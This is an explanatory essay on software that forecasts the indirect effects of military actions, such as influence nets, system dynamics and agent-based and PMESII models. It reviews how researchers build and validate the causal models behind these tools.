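# Software that forecasts the indirect effects of military actions, and how people check its forecasts

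## What the tools are and what they are asked to forecast

Some military planning software uses an explicit model of causes and effects to compute the probable effects of a proposed action. American researchers began building such programs in the 1990s for planners who wanted to change an opponent's decisions and so had to consider effects beyond the damage a strike does. A planner might ask what would happen if a river crossing were closed, and what that would lead to in turn.

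### Actions and their effects

*Thinking Effects* (Mann, Endersby and Searle, 2002), a study from the US Air Force's Air University, describes almost exactly this case. Aircraft collapse a span of a road bridge. Traffic stops or takes another route. Military supplies reach the front late, and the enemy becomes less able to keep fighting there, which was the purpose of the attack.

Bombing the bridge is the action, something the planner's own side can choose to do. The broken bridge is its direct effect, because no other effect comes between them. The effects that follow from the broken bridge are indirect. Planners also count the steps from the action, so the halted traffic is a second-order effect and the late supplies are a third-order effect.

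Whether an effect is desired or undesired depends on the planner's purpose, and one action often produces both kinds. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies bombed railway marshalling yards to keep German reinforcements and supplies away from the coast. According to Mann and colleagues, the raids achieved this and also helped to bring down the German war economy, a benefit beyond their original purpose. But they wrecked railways that the Allied armies later wanted to use to move their own troops and supplies across France.

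A course of action is a candidate plan that specifies a set of actions and when each one happens. The same actions in a different order are a different course of action and may have different results.

Indirect effects soon extend beyond military matters. Damage to an electricity grid causes blackouts that disrupt fuel deliveries to airfields, and the fuel shortage disrupts air operations. The blackouts also cut power to hospitals and sewage works. Some tools therefore model a whole country, covering its political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information conditions. Planners call these PMESII models, after the initials of the six conditions.

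### What makes a tool knowledge-based

In a knowledge-based tool, people write the causal statements, usually after questioning experts, and an analyst can read and change them. Rosen and Smith described one such program in *Influencing Global Situations*, the Situational Influence Assessment Module (SIAM), which they helped develop at the contractor Science Applications International Corporation. Their example is the crisis that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. One box on the screen holds the statement "King Fahd permits entry of foreign military units". Links lead from it to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States is resolved to push Iraq out, and from there to the statement that he decides to withdraw peacefully. Experts set the strength of each link with a slider and can record their comments and source beside it.

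Someone who doubts the program's forecast can find the link that produced it, see what the experts based that link on, change its strength and run the calculation again. Rosen and Smith wanted this because the usual alternative is a workshop of specialists followed by a written summary, which very rarely records the assumptions and reasoning behind the conclusions. The next staff to face the same crisis then has to start over.

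A system that learned to forecast from data has no written statements about cause and effect for an analyst to dispute. A neural network trained on records of past conflicts, for instance, stores what it has learned as numerical weights. It might still forecast better than a system built on experts' statements, because experts can clearly state a cause that is false. Writing the cause down only gives a colleague the chance to notice the error.

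### Effects-based operations, and why decisions are harder to forecast than damage

The early tools developed alongside what officers call effects-based operations, a style of planning that starts from the desired effects and works back to the actions that might cause them. Davis (2001), in *Effects-Based Operations*, a monograph from the research institute RAND, gave a fuller definition, in which planners consider "the full range of direct, indirect, and cascading effects" that military, diplomatic, psychological and economic instruments may achieve, with different degrees of probability. Davis himself added the clause about probability. It means planners can reasonably ask for a plan that improves the odds, rather than one that will work.

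Effects-based planners first decide what effect they want and then choose how to achieve it, whereas target-based planners pick enemy assets and apply enough force to destroy them. *Course of Action Analysis within an Effects-Based Operational Context* (Senglaub, 2001), a Sandia National Laboratories report, gives the example of forcing the enemy to resupply his troops by slower routes. Disabling his railways or suppressing his air transport might achieve this, and the planner can choose whichever uses fewer resources.

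Davis traced the enthusiasm for this approach to young Air Force officers who were appalled by how the United States used airpower in Vietnam and who got their first major chance to do better in the 1991 Gulf War. The approach has had military and civilian critics since it was named.

The same war offers a historical answer to the question about the river crossing. The planners of the air campaign wanted to cut the supply lines into the Kuwait theatre. Davis adapted a scorecard from the Air Force's survey of the campaign, and its entry for railways and bridges records that the bombing destroyed all the bridges, that the Iraqis found workarounds, and that the effects were short-term. A forecaster who correctly predicted the destruction of the bridges would therefore have been too optimistic in assuming that it would cut off supplies to the front, because the Iraqis were repairing and rerouting.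 The entry for Iraq's leadership records that coalition aircraft substantially reduced telecommunications, but lists the extent of the disruption to the government as unknown.

The physical damage from a military action is usually meant to influence an adversary's decision. The damage is easier to forecast than the decision because engineers have good models of physical things. Wagenhals and Levis (2002), in *Modeling Support of Effects-Based Operations in War Games*, noted that models based on physics and engineering can predict how various actions affect a physical system. They thought such models were less appropriate for belief and reasoning, so they used probabilities instead.

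Davis collected reasons to be humble about that part. People do not behave consistently in circumstances that look the same. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers reasoned differently from day to day, depending on how vivid an image was, the order in which events reached them, and how tired they were. In 1999, NATO's highest officials, despite their resources, almost unanimously expected Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to give in soon after the bombing began, but he did not.

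When Milosevic gave in, nobody could say exactly why. The air campaign had become more effective, ground forces were preparing to invade, politics inside Serbia had begun to worry him, and he may simply have been worn out. This makes it hard to check a causal model against history, because we know the outcome but may never know what caused it.

The reactions of populations are no easier to forecast. Coalition planners in 1991 attacked Iraq's electrical system partly in the hope of turning Iraqis against Saddam Hussein. Mann and colleagues concluded that he instead exploited his people's suffering to damage the image of the United States in the Arab world, and that the attacks may have achieved the opposite of the policy goal. They also judged that planners have historically found it extremely difficult to predict effects beyond the third order with any certainty.

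Senglaub described a war as moving through a series of states, none of which is ever known exactly from intelligence. He argued that combat is mathematically chaotic, so a small mistake about the present state can quickly become a large departure from the planned path.

The best argument for modeling minds, which Davis borrowed from Jay Forrester of MIT, is that an analyst who leaves out a factor because it is hard to measure has in effect assumed that it does nothing. Davis remarked that if the Israeli army had ignored cohesion, morale and training in 1967 and 1973, it would have surrendered before the fighting started. Sandia National Laboratories makes the same argument in a set of slides. It also criticizes the usual methods, such as expert panels and role play, because they tend to concentrate on first-order effects and often depend on the personalities in the room. This criticism is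 partly promotional, since Sandia was introducing its own tool.

Forrester seems right that a leader's reaction shouldn't be treated as zero. But that doesn't establish that an expert's guess is better than assuming zero, and a guess with the wrong sign can do more harm than leaving the reaction out. As an example, critics of effects-based operations could point to bombing meant to break a population's will, which has often hardened it, as in Nazi Germany.

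### From influence nets to COMPASS

The oldest of these tools use influence nets, which are diagrams of linked statements where each link shows that one statement makes another more or less likely. Wagenhals and Levis dated the use of influence nets to 1994, and SIAM comes from the same few years. Around 2000, they and colleagues at George Mason University built CAESAR II/EB, a program that added timing to the net so that a planner could see how the probability of an effect rose and fell over the days of a campaign. They took it to the Naval War College's large annual war game, Global, in 2000 and 2001. Pythia, a later program, also uses timed influence nets.

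COMPOEX, which ran from about 2007 to 2009, was a more ambitious project. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, had started it under the name Integrated Battle Command, and its first programme manager wanted a practical way to join many PMESII models into one system. In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hansberger, Spain and Schreiber described its purpose as testing models at several levels of detail, together with a tool for exploring options, in operational-level planning, which deals with whole campaigns and falls between national strategy and single engagements.

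Later programmes took up narrower problems. *Toward Culturally Informed Option Awareness for Influence Operations with S-CAT* (Murray, Lowrance and colleagues, 2011) describes S-CAT, a tool for thinking through the plausible effects of an action where culture has a large influence that is easy to miss. Sandia's DYMATICA models how individuals and groups inside a state or other organisation might respond to an action, and what countermoves they might make.

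DARPA's COMPASS deals with situations between peace and conventional war. Adversary actions there are subtle and hard to detect, according to Sandia National Laboratories, which served on the government's test team for the programme. Space War's *DARPA Demonstrates Competition Tool at Combatant Command* reports that COMPASS uses what the article calls advanced AI to help search large streams of data for signs of a rival's campaign and display the evidence behind each hypothesis. Unlike SIAM, which starts from an action the planner might take, COMPASS must first work out what the other side is already doing.

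Most published evidence on how well these tools work dates from the mid-1990s to about 2010, but the tools now available also use machine learning and language models.

### Organising thought, ranking options, predicting outcomes

People claim that these tools organise a staff's thinking, rank its options, and predict what will happen. These claims are often made together and are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

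For the 2001 war game, Wagenhals and Levis built an influence net to compute the probability that Red, the fictional enemy, would decide against further aggression. The probability was 0.25 at the start. It rose to 0.48 if the friendly side carried out only its information operations, which were efforts to shape what Red believed, and to 0.87 if the friendly side carried out every action in the plan.

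A staff that only wants to organise its thinking can nearly ignore those figures. It benefits if drawing the net makes people write out why Red might hold back and which action bears on which reason. Rosen and Smith called this the primary benefit of their method, which captures what experts know and how they reason as they work together. An evaluator could check the claim by giving the same problem to staffs with and without the tool and comparing how many side effects they notice.

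Ranking plans requires more of the forecast, because the staff now relies on the full plan being better than information operations alone. The advice would still be sound even if both probabilities were far too high, provided their order is right. Rosen and Smith described their results only as a relative ranking of influence, and warned that the method gives no fail-safe proof that anyone can predict an event.

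Even a ranking can be wrong if the experts leave out something that affects one option but not the others. In Rosen and Smith's sample net for the Kuwait crisis, King Fahd's decision to admit foreign troops came out as the most significant point at which to apply pressure. They noted that pressing him might also move oil prices, anger Saudi Arabia's partners in OPEC and possibly raise Saddam Hussein's standing among Arab nations, all of which would make a peaceful withdrawal less likely. The net had no links for these effects, so a planner who worked from it alone would have rated the action too highly and seen no sign of the error.

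Prediction is the most demanding claim. As a prediction, 0.48 means that across many situations given that figure, the enemy should hold back in roughly half. Planners seldom have many comparable situations to check. They usually have one crisis, and neither outcome would refute a forecast of 0.48. A single failure would count somewhat more against a forecast of 0.87, but it wouldn't refute that either.

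Some experts on these models do not claim that the models can predict. Kott and Morse (2016), in *The Role of PMESII Modeling in a Continuous Cycle of Anticipation*, pointed out that any collection of PMESII models is bound to be incomplete, that nobody understands well how to combine different kinds of models, and that the resulting tools are difficult to validate. They urged readers to use the tools with great caution, and only as aids to human analysis and decision-making.

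## Choosing a kind of model for the question

A planner needs one kind of model to forecast whether a town will lose its water supply and another to forecast whether its mayor will change sides. The kinds of model differ in how an effect spreads through them, what knowledge they need, and how much a person can check.

### Engineering models of physical networks

An engineering model represents a system such as a power grid as a set of installations and the lines between them, each with a capacity. Suppose two power lines that can each carry 60 megawatts feed a town that uses 100. If an air strike cuts one line, the other still delivers 60, and the town is 40 megawatts short. The model then calculates how the shortage affects whatever runs on electricity, such as the water pumps, and whatever needs the water.

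To build a systems engineering model, an analyst needs to know the network's layout and capacities, and what backup generators and fuel it has. An engineer can check most of this against plans or photographs. Davis thought systems engineering worked well for problems such as stopping a complex facility from functioning without excessive or permanent damage.

These models tend to err in predicting what the people who run the network will do. A model of Iraq's bridges in 1991 could have represented every span correctly and still missed the workarounds. An engineer can add repair times and alternative routes, but must guess how hard the enemy will work at repairs.

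### Rules and ontologies

An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject, their properties, and the relations that can hold between them. If its builders add if-then rules, a program can draw conclusions about a particular case, including how one effect leads to another. For example, if a military computer shares a data centre with a hospital, and an attack disables the data centre, the program infers that the hospital loses service.

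*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a model of this kind for attacks on an enemy's AI systems. The model's main classes cover the target, the operation, the attack and the effects. One rule requires the decision to include some way of reducing the harm when the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe". An officer who objects can see exactly which two values triggered the rule. But someone has to supply the probability, and the rule doesn't apply to a case entered at 0.74.

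The other rule that Maathuis and Cools wrote out seems to contain two mistakes when checked against their own definitions. It puts the attack in a position that the definitions reserve for the human decision-maker, and it classes a decision as a kind of effect.

The evaluation used one invented case, a malware attack on a decision-support system that shares its data infrastructure with civilian hospitals. The model represented the likely hospital outages, but the shared infrastructure was already part of the case. So the exercise didn't test whether the model would help a staff discover a dependency that nobody had entered. Rules suit questions with settled criteria, such as whether a plan affects a protected site.

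### Influence nets and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of statements linked by cause and effect. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. When an action makes one statement more likely, the change passes along the links and alters the probabilities of the others.

The tables quickly become too large for experts to fill in. A statement with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 combinations. For an influence net, the experts give only a baseline probability for the effect and two causal strengths per link, one for when the cause is true and one for when it is false. That makes 21 numbers for ten causes, and a formula called CAST logic calculates the full table from them.

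Both kinds suit a question about one decision with many reasons for and against it, such as whether a leader will withdraw his army. As in SIAM, a person can dispute any link, but the diagram leaves a lot out. Levis (2010) noted in *Computational Modeling of Cultural Dimensions in Adversary Organizations* that influence nets describe causes and effects among groups at a high level. To learn who talks to whom in the enemy's government, an analyst needs a model of its social network, which shows little about the chain of command.

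### Why feedback needs another form

Suppose insecurity cuts trade, and lost trade increases insecurity because people without work join armed groups. An influence net can't include both links, because the program computes the probability of each effect from its causes, and here each would have to be computed before the other.

An analyst can get round this by drawing separate boxes for each month, so that insecurity in January reduces trade in January, which raises insecurity in February. The diagram stays manageable for one loop over a few months, but becomes very large with several loops over two years.

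System dynamics represents feedback loops directly. The modeler defines stocks, which are quantities that build up or drain away, and flows, which are the rates at which stocks change. In a model of an insurgent group, the number of fighters might be a stock, with recruitment and casualties as its flows.

Here is the trade loop with invented numbers. A province normally has 20 attacks a month, and its trade stands at 100. Then a police garrison leaves, and attacks jump to 36. The model has two rules:

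- Trade falls each month by half a point for every attack above 20.
- Attacks rise by one for every point of trade lost in the month before.

In the first month there are 16 attacks above the normal level, so trade falls by 8 points to 92. Those 8 lost points add 8 attacks in the second month, which makes 44. That is 24 above normal, so trade falls by another 12 points.

| Month | Attacks | Trade lost in the month | Trade at the end | Trade at the end without the feedback |
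|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 8 | 92 | 92 |
| 2 | 44 | 12 | 80 | 84 |
| 3 | 56 | 18 | 62 | 76 |

The last column shows what happens if lost trade has no influence on attacks, which then stay at 36. The two versions give the same results in the first month. By the third, the province has lost 38 points of trade with the feedback and 24 without it.

The forecast depends heavily on the strength of the loop. If each lost point of trade produced only half an attack, trade would end the third month at 69.5 instead of 62. If the original rules run for two more months, trade falls below zero, which is impossible. In a real province something would slow the decline; traders might hire guards, or the government might send the police back. Modelers call this balancing feedback, and they call the loop between trade and attacks reinforcing feedback. A model that includes reinforcing loops but leaves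 out balancing ones will almost always forecast collapse.

System dynamics suits questions about whether a problem will grow or settle down. A person can read every stock, flow and rule in the model, but it's much harder to predict how a dozen interacting loops will behave together, so the analyst has to run the model.

A model can have stocks and flows without having feedback. In *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, a paper for a 2026 conference, Maathuis modelled the legal test of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Maathuis wanted to see what changes when psychological injury counts as harm alongside physical injury.

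The model has four inputs. Injuries, deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and civilian property is either damaged or not. That gives 54 combinations, and a table based on experts' rules labels each one proportional or disproportionate. At each step the program draws a combination, looks up its label and adds one to a running count. Of the 54 combinations, 34 are proportional when only physical harm is considered, and 30 when psychological harm is included.

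The stocks are running counts that don't affect later inputs. Maathuis acknowledges this in describing the base model, although the abstract mentions feedback loops. The fall of about 7 percentage points is therefore just a net change of four rows in the experts' table. Maathuis also ran significance tests, but these only confirm a difference between two tables that were designed to differ. The tests don't show whether a military lawyer would agree with the labels, which could be checked by showing the lawyer the rows that changed. In a version with real feedback, heavy civilian harm in one attack might restrict the force used in the next, a loop that Maathuis gives as an example.

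### Simulating people and groups

In an agent-based simulation, each actor has its own goals and rules, and the actors respond to one another at each step. An actor may be a leader, an organisation or a section of the population. An effect spreads because one actor's move changes the situation the next one faces. The model's builders don't specify the overall result, so it can surprise them.

Levis's report includes a simulation of the group that bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998. The simulated members passed equipment and skills to one another and carried out tasks in a fixed order. The researchers removed members in 64 ways, varying the method of selection, the number removed and the timing. A surviving member who remembered a removed colleague's contacts could take over those contacts.

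Removing more than 30 percent of the group early on often stopped the attack altogether. But when the researchers removed only the member with the heaviest workload early on, the group finished its mission about 4 percent faster than when they left it alone. That difference could easily be chance, because the program decides many events at random. The slowest task was renting a house, which had to happen before the bomb factory could start, and a planner might find that detail more useful than any of the percentages.

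The simulation needed each member's tasks, skills and contacts. The researchers worked years after the bombings, and a staff facing an active cell would know far less about its members. A person can read the rules for each member and replay a run, but may struggle to explain why a hundred runs came out as they did. Different rules can also produce the same overall pattern, so a realistic-looking result is weak evidence that the rules are right.

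Athena, a US Army simulation, models civilians as whole groups. Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) used it in *Assessments of Operations in the Information Environment* to study how American, Chinese and Russian messages might affect opinion in the Philippines and the eastern Mediterranean. Their Philippine version had 19 neighbourhoods, 42 civilian groups and four actors competing for influence: the Philippine government, its armed forces, the Chinese Communist Party and the United States.

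Each group has a mood, which is a weighted average of its satisfaction with four things: its say in how it is governed, its quality of life, respect for its culture, and its safety. If safety carries half the weight for a certain group, an action that raises its satisfaction with safety by 10 points raises its mood by 5. An actor whose troops make a neighbourhood safer can gain support there. That support gives the actor influence, and with enough influence it gains control. Residents blame whoever is in control when things go wrong, so an actor that gains control can later lose support.

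Athena computes all this with six linked models, including political, economic and social ones, which exchange results every simulated week. It also logs the rules behind each week's changes, so an analyst can trace a jump in opinion.

However, the log can't correct a poor comparison. Lee and colleagues reported that Filipino support for the United States rose more when the American government spoke openly about unrest at home. They describe one run in which the United States admits its problems and gives the Philippines little practical help, and another in which it keeps quiet and gives more. Their account of the results swaps the candid and quiet runs. If that account is right, the candid run may also have had the extra military and economic help, which could explain the rise.

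They also found that people in the eastern Mediterranean mostly side with actors who share their beliefs, but the simulation could hardly have shown anything else, because Athena's designers had made groups shift their support according to their beliefs. The finding about timing is more interesting. When American and European replies to Russian messages went through the usual approvals in the simulation, Russia overtook the West in influence within 24 weeks. Immediate replies did much better, while messages sent in advance did little good. This is only a hypothesis, because the size of each message's effect comes from the model. Lee and colleagues also listed as a limitation the shortage of experts to review their interpretations.

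### What joining models adds and costs

Athena's six models belong to one program. A PMESII suite may instead join models that different teams wrote for different purposes. COMPOEX did this with a shared list of variables, often more than 10,000. Every simulated week, each model read the values it needed from the list and wrote its own results back. This let a system-dynamics model of the economy affect an agent-based model of a power struggle.

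Joining models of different subjects lets an analyst follow an effect from one subject to another. The National Academies' *Common Challenges in IOS Modeling*, a chapter on models of individuals, organisations and societies, gives an example. In an infrastructure model, a substation powers a water plant, which supplies an oil field, which feeds a refinery, which makes fuel for the generators that power the substation. A separate social model estimates how angry a town becomes when it runs short of power, drinking water, fuel or food. When an analyst joins the two, they can forecast the public anger caused by a strike on the substation, which neither model could do alone.

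Even in this small example, the models don't fit together, because the social model needs a figure for food that the infrastructure model doesn't produce. The National Academies describe other mismatches. One model may use exact numbers where another uses low, medium and high. Two models may have different names for the same thing, or measure uncertainty on scales that don't convert easily.

Programmers can fix many of these problems, but a conflict between assumptions is harder to fix because the joined software may still run normally. The National Academies recommend separating the question of whether two models can run together from questions about their assumptions and validity.

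The trade loop shows how such a conflict could arise. Suppose an economist estimated the province's normal trade from a year that already had 36 attacks a month, so the estimate already includes the 8 points of monthly loss. If someone connects that model to a security model that subtracts trade for every attack above 20, the suite counts the loss twice. Each team can defend its own model because the error is in the connection, which may not be either team's responsibility.

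Levis argued that joined models and their data must not contain assumptions that invalidate the connection. He and his colleagues found that most published connections worked for the example in hand but gave no general method. Young and Ezell, in *Validation Risk in Hierarchical Models*, proposed checking how well the concepts in two models match and measuring how much one model's output shifts when the other supplies its data. An analyst could then examine the connections with large shifts first.

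*Comparing Validation Results for Two DIME/PMESII Models* (Hartley, 2010) scores models from 0 to 5 for how well founded they are. Newtonian physics scores 5, and a plausible idea that some experts accept scores 2. Hartley warns that a suite of models can score badly even when its parts score well, because the connections between the parts are weaker. Most social theories start near the bottom of the scale, and few have well-tested links to any other theory.

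Hartley also compared a narrow model with a broad one. Senturion uses a well-tested theory of bargaining to forecast the outcome of political competition over an issue, and it covers 43 variables. The Interim Semi-static Stability Model uses expert opinion to track whole emergencies, and it covers 404. Senturion looks better on average scores, but it has no infrastructure variables, so it couldn't help with a question about electricity. Hartley considered each model satisfactory for its own purpose. A planner should therefore ask about the specific links a forecast relies on, because some may be guesswork even when a model's average score is good.

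An analyst can use several models without joining their software by running them separately and transferring the results by hand. This is slow, but it forces someone to look at each number passed between models. Davis argued for a family of models and games, in which simple models explore many possibilities, detailed ones examine a few closely, and each helps to correct the others. He warned that without major investment, such a family would exist only in slide presentations. For a question that crosses only one or two boundaries between models, transferring results by hand still seems safer than joining the software, since a person can check two connections but probably not several hundred.

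| Question | Suitable model | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Which services stop if this substation fails? | Engineering model of the network | People repair, reroute or ration in ways the model leaves out |
| Does this plan break a rule on civilian harm? | Rules and an ontology | Nobody entered the dependency that matters, or a case falls just below a threshold |
| How likely is this leader to withdraw? | Influence net or Bayesian network | The experts omitted a cause, or the situation contains a loop |
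| Will this shortage or conflict grow or settle down? | System dynamics | A wrong loop strength or a missing balancing loop compounds over time |
| How might rival groups react to one another? | Agent-based simulation | The rules of behaviour are guesses, and the overall result is hard to trace |
| How would economic damage change politics? | PMESII suite, or separate models that an analyst connects | The parts rest on conflicting assumptions or count one effect twice |

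## Building the model from experts, texts and language models

Every kind of causal model needs someone to say what causes what, and usually how strongly. For an influence net, an analyst traditionally gets this from a group of experts by asking them a fixed series of questions. This is slow, so developers have also tried to take causal links from older models, documents and, most recently, language models.

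### Questioning the experts

Suppose a planner wants a Red commander to pull his brigade out of a town. The experts first write this effect as a sentence that will turn out to be true or false, such as "The Red commander withdraws his brigade from the town by 1 June". "Red's resolve weakens" is too vague, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether it had happened. The experts also write such a sentence for each effect the planner wants to avoid.

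They then name an observable sign of each effect. A sign of the withdrawal might be loaded trucks leaving the town to the north. Levis and his colleagues included naming these signs in the first step of their procedure, and the staff later uses them to judge whether the plan is working. If nobody can think of a sign, the staff will probably never find out whether the forecast was right.

Next the experts work backwards. They ask what would make the commander more or less likely to withdraw, and write each answer as another statement, such as "his supplies run short" or "his superiors order him to stay." Then they ask the same question about each of those statements. Supplies would run short if trucks couldn't cross the river, and trucks couldn't cross if aircraft destroyed the bridge. The planner controls the air strike, so that branch of the diagram ends there. Other branches end at conditions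 outside the planner's control, such as a flood, and the experts give each of these a starting probability.

Working backwards only finds causes of the effects already on the list, so the experts also start from each action and ask what else it would do. Closing the bridge stops food and ambulances as well as military trucks, and that might turn the townspeople against the side that bombed it. Rosen and Smith put the search for side effects late in their method, after the experts have found the most promising places to apply pressure. By then the planner already has an attractive plan, so skipping the search is tempting.

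Once the diagram is complete, the experts put numbers on it. Experts using SIAM answer two questions about each link:

- If the cause were certainly true, would the effect become more likely, less likely or neither, and by how much?
- If the cause were certainly false, would the effect become more likely, less likely or neither, and by how much?

The answers become the two causal strengths, which need not be equal and opposite. If Red's high command ordered a withdrawal, the commander would almost certainly obey, so an expert might answer 0.9 to the first question. Without an order, he might still withdraw on his own initiative, so the expert might answer only -0.2 to the second.

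Rosen and Smith admitted that the pair of questions can be confusing at first, because an expert who knows that a cause is true may see no point in considering what would follow if it were false. They ask both because the planner wants to know what would happen if the situation changed. An expert can also easily describe today's situation by mistake instead of the link. SIAM normally colours each statement by how likely it is, but it shows both ends of a link in grey while the expert sets the strengths.

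Each effect also needs a baseline probability, which is how likely it would be without any influence from the causes in the model. This may be the hardest number to defend, because a commander always either has supplies or lacks them, so nobody can observe the case the baseline describes. The procedure that Levis and his colleagues describe lets the modeler leave the baseline at 0.5. If the commander has held the town for two years, 0.5 is a strong assumption even though it looks neutral, because it means he is as likely to leave as to stay.

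The notes that experts keep in SIAM beside each number help only if they are specific. A useful note beside the 0.9 would list the earlier orders the commander obeyed and cite the report that describes them. A note that reads only "expert judgement" gives a later reader nothing to check.

### How many numbers the experts must supply

For an effect with *n* yes-or-no causes, a Bayesian network needs 2^*n* probabilities and an influence net needs 2*n* + 1 numbers, so the influence net's advantage grows with the number of causes.

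| Causes of the effect | Bayesian network | Influence net |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 64 | 13 |
| 8 | 256 | 17 |

The influence net needs more numbers than the Bayesian network when there are only one or two causes. With six causes, and two minutes of discussion for each number, the experts would need just over two hours for the Bayesian network and 26 minutes for the influence net. Many of the Bayesian network's 64 questions would also involve strange combinations of causes. For example, few experts have a view on what a commander would do if he had no supplies and no orders, the townspeople were friendly, the river was in flood, reinforcements were on their way and his government had just fallen.

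Adding a seventh cause doubles the Bayesian table to 128 entries, and the experts have to reconsider the old entries because they estimated them without specifying whether the new cause was present. An influence net needs only two more numbers. Levis and his colleagues gave this as one reason for using CAST logic.

However, 13 numbers can't represent everything that 64 can. Suppose a threat would make the commander back down if it came with an offer that saved his honour, but would make him more determined to resist if it came alone. An expert can record this in a table with four rows. An influence net gives the threat the same causal strength with or without the offer. The team can work around this by adding a statement such as "The commander receives a threat without an offer", but only if someone notices that the two causes interact.

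### How well experts fill in a table

Garn and Louvieris (2015), in *Conditional probability generation methods for high reliability effects-based decision making*, asked two groups of four military experts to fill in a small table with the chances that a military effect, such as securing an objective, was achieved, at risk or not achieved. The chances depended on the situation (good, critical or bad) and on morale relative to the enemy's (high, equal or low), which made nine combinations.

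The experts' estimates for the same entry in the table differed by up to 25 percent before they agreed. They also judged the situation, morale and outcome at various moments in a set of military scenarios, which gave the researchers 54 distinct cases. The most likely outcome according to the table matched the experts' judgement in 40 of the 54 cases, or 74 percent.

The experts therefore disagreed with their own table about a quarter of the time. They may have been poor at turning their knowledge into probabilities, or they may have noticed something in individual cases, such as difficult terrain, that the table did not include. Either explanation would worry a planner who relied on the table.

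Garn and Louvieris then used a statistical method to calculate a new table from the 54 cases. Their best version matched the experts' judgement in about 98 percent of the cases, and they concluded that such tables are better than the ones experts write. But they seem to have tested the table on the same cases they fitted it to, so the high score is weak evidence for the method. In a separate study of burnt forests, they set aside 14 cases for testing, and the fitted tables gave the right outcome in 13, so the method may well be useful.

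The fitted table itself gives a better reason for doubt. These are the probabilities that the effect is achieved:

| Situation | Relative morale | Experts' table | Fitted table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | High | 95% | 49.1% |
| Good | Equal | 85% | 84.2% |
| Good | Low | 70% | 0% |
| Critical | High | 50% | 0% |
| Critical | Equal | 50% | 0% |
| Critical | Low | 25% | 60.8% |
| Bad | High | 5% | 70% |
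| Bad | Equal | 3% | 0% |
| Bad | Low | 2% | 23.8% |

According to the fitted table, a force with high morale is more likely to succeed in a bad situation than in a good one, which an officer would immediately reject. The 54 cases probably included too few examples of some combinations, so the method could fill those rows with almost any values without lowering its score. The experts' table scored worse but makes sense, and a planner facing a combination missing from the 54 cases would be safer using it.

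Garn and Louvieris didn't test causal strengths, so experts might do better with the two questions used in SIAM. Because the cases came from scenarios, answers couldn't be checked against a real operation, and "correct" only meant agreeing with the experts.

### Reusing an old model as a template

Levis and his colleagues found that many experts struggled to express what they knew as an influence net, especially when starting from a blank screen. They proposed templates, which are influence nets with the names taken out.

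One example starts with the statement that if the Kurds in Iraq's northern provinces find that the new administration respects their rights, they will cooperate more with its development plans. In the template version, if an ethnic minority in some administrative area finds its rights respected, it will take part in some development activity. An analyst facing a new situation fills in the minority, the area and the activity.

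The researchers also wrote a program, Castalia, that fills the gaps automatically from an ontology. They built an influence net of the events leading up to the 1998 bombing of the American embassy in Kenya and turned it into a template. When they gave Castalia data about the embassy bombing in Tanzania, it produced a net that included several of the people and much of the equipment involved. It left the trainer's name blank because the data didn't identify the trainer, and the blank is useful because it shows an analyst what to look for.

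It was an easy test, though, because the same organisation carried out both bombings on the same day, and the researchers took their information from a single investigative report. A template that transfers from Kenya to Tanzania might not transfer to a group that works differently.

As the researchers define it, a template includes causal strengths, delays and baseline probabilities as well as a list of possible causes. An analyst who fills in only the names therefore accepts numbers that someone chose for another place, and should check them as carefully as if they were new.

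The rules that fill the gaps need checking too. One of Castalia's rules is supposed to find a terrorist leader and his funding. As printed, it looks for a known terrorist of high rank and a source of money, but doesn't require the money to be his. With data on several groups, it could link a leader to another group's funds. A person who knew the groups would spot the mistake in the finished diagram, but might miss it when reading the rule.

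### Extracting actors and causes from text

A program can also search documents for material to put in the model. Levis's team used one called AutoMap, which turns a text into a network of connected words and then picks out the people, organisations, resources, places, activities and beliefs. An analyst supervises the process.

Drawing a diagram of the people around a leader can reveal omissions from a model. In a case study of a crisis between India and Pakistan, the team drew one for India's foreign minister. It included the deputy prime minister, L. K. Advani, who was missing from the first versions of the team's influence net and its model of the government. The omission of such a prominent figure suggests how easily a team can leave someone out.

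A link between two people doesn't show cause and effect. If a newspaper reports that a minister met a general, a program can record the link, but an analyst still has to decide whether the meeting made war more likely.

Later programs look for the causes as well. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (USC ISI) developed one called ELICIT, which reads news reports, discussion forums and military reports. It can find a causal claim in one document, such as a statement that an attack led to further protests. It can also compare sources, for example by counting attacks in many documents and checking whether the counts are related to the protests recorded in a database.

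Each method can produce a false link. The reporter who wrote the sentence may have been wrong about why people protested. Attacks and protests might both rise because food prices went up, in which case preventing the attacks wouldn't prevent the protests. ELICIT can show an analyst that someone made a claim or that two numbers moved together, which is a reason to investigate the link but not enough to base a plan on.

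### DARPA's Causal Exploration programme

ELICIT was part of Causal Exploration, a programme that DARPA set up to help planners build causal models themselves. According to DARPA's *Causal Exploration of Complex Operational Environments*, existing tools took a long time to set up, relied on databases that didn't update automatically, and needed expert modelers to run them and interpret the results. DARPA wanted planners to model their own situation quickly and keep the model current. The programme concentrated on irregular conflicts, where political, ethnic and economic tensions combine.

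The programme's manager, Steve Jameson, told C4ISRNET (2018), "We are not building tools that will predict the future." He said the tools would give a range of likely outcomes and some explanation of why an approach would lead to them. Such a range is still a forecast, and these ranges can be wrong if the real outcome falls outside them more often than it should.

*CauseWorks*, by Kapler, Gray and colleagues, describes the software of the same name, which was the part of the programme that planners saw. Military teams usually start on a complicated problem by sketching it on a whiteboard. Six to nine people work for about three days and typically produce a sketch of 10 to 20 factors that a computer cannot run. CauseWorks provides a digital whiteboard. When a planner writes a label such as "Economic Growth in Canada", the software searches for related factors and causal links that other programs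 have extracted from thousands of documents. The planner can accept a suggestion with a click.

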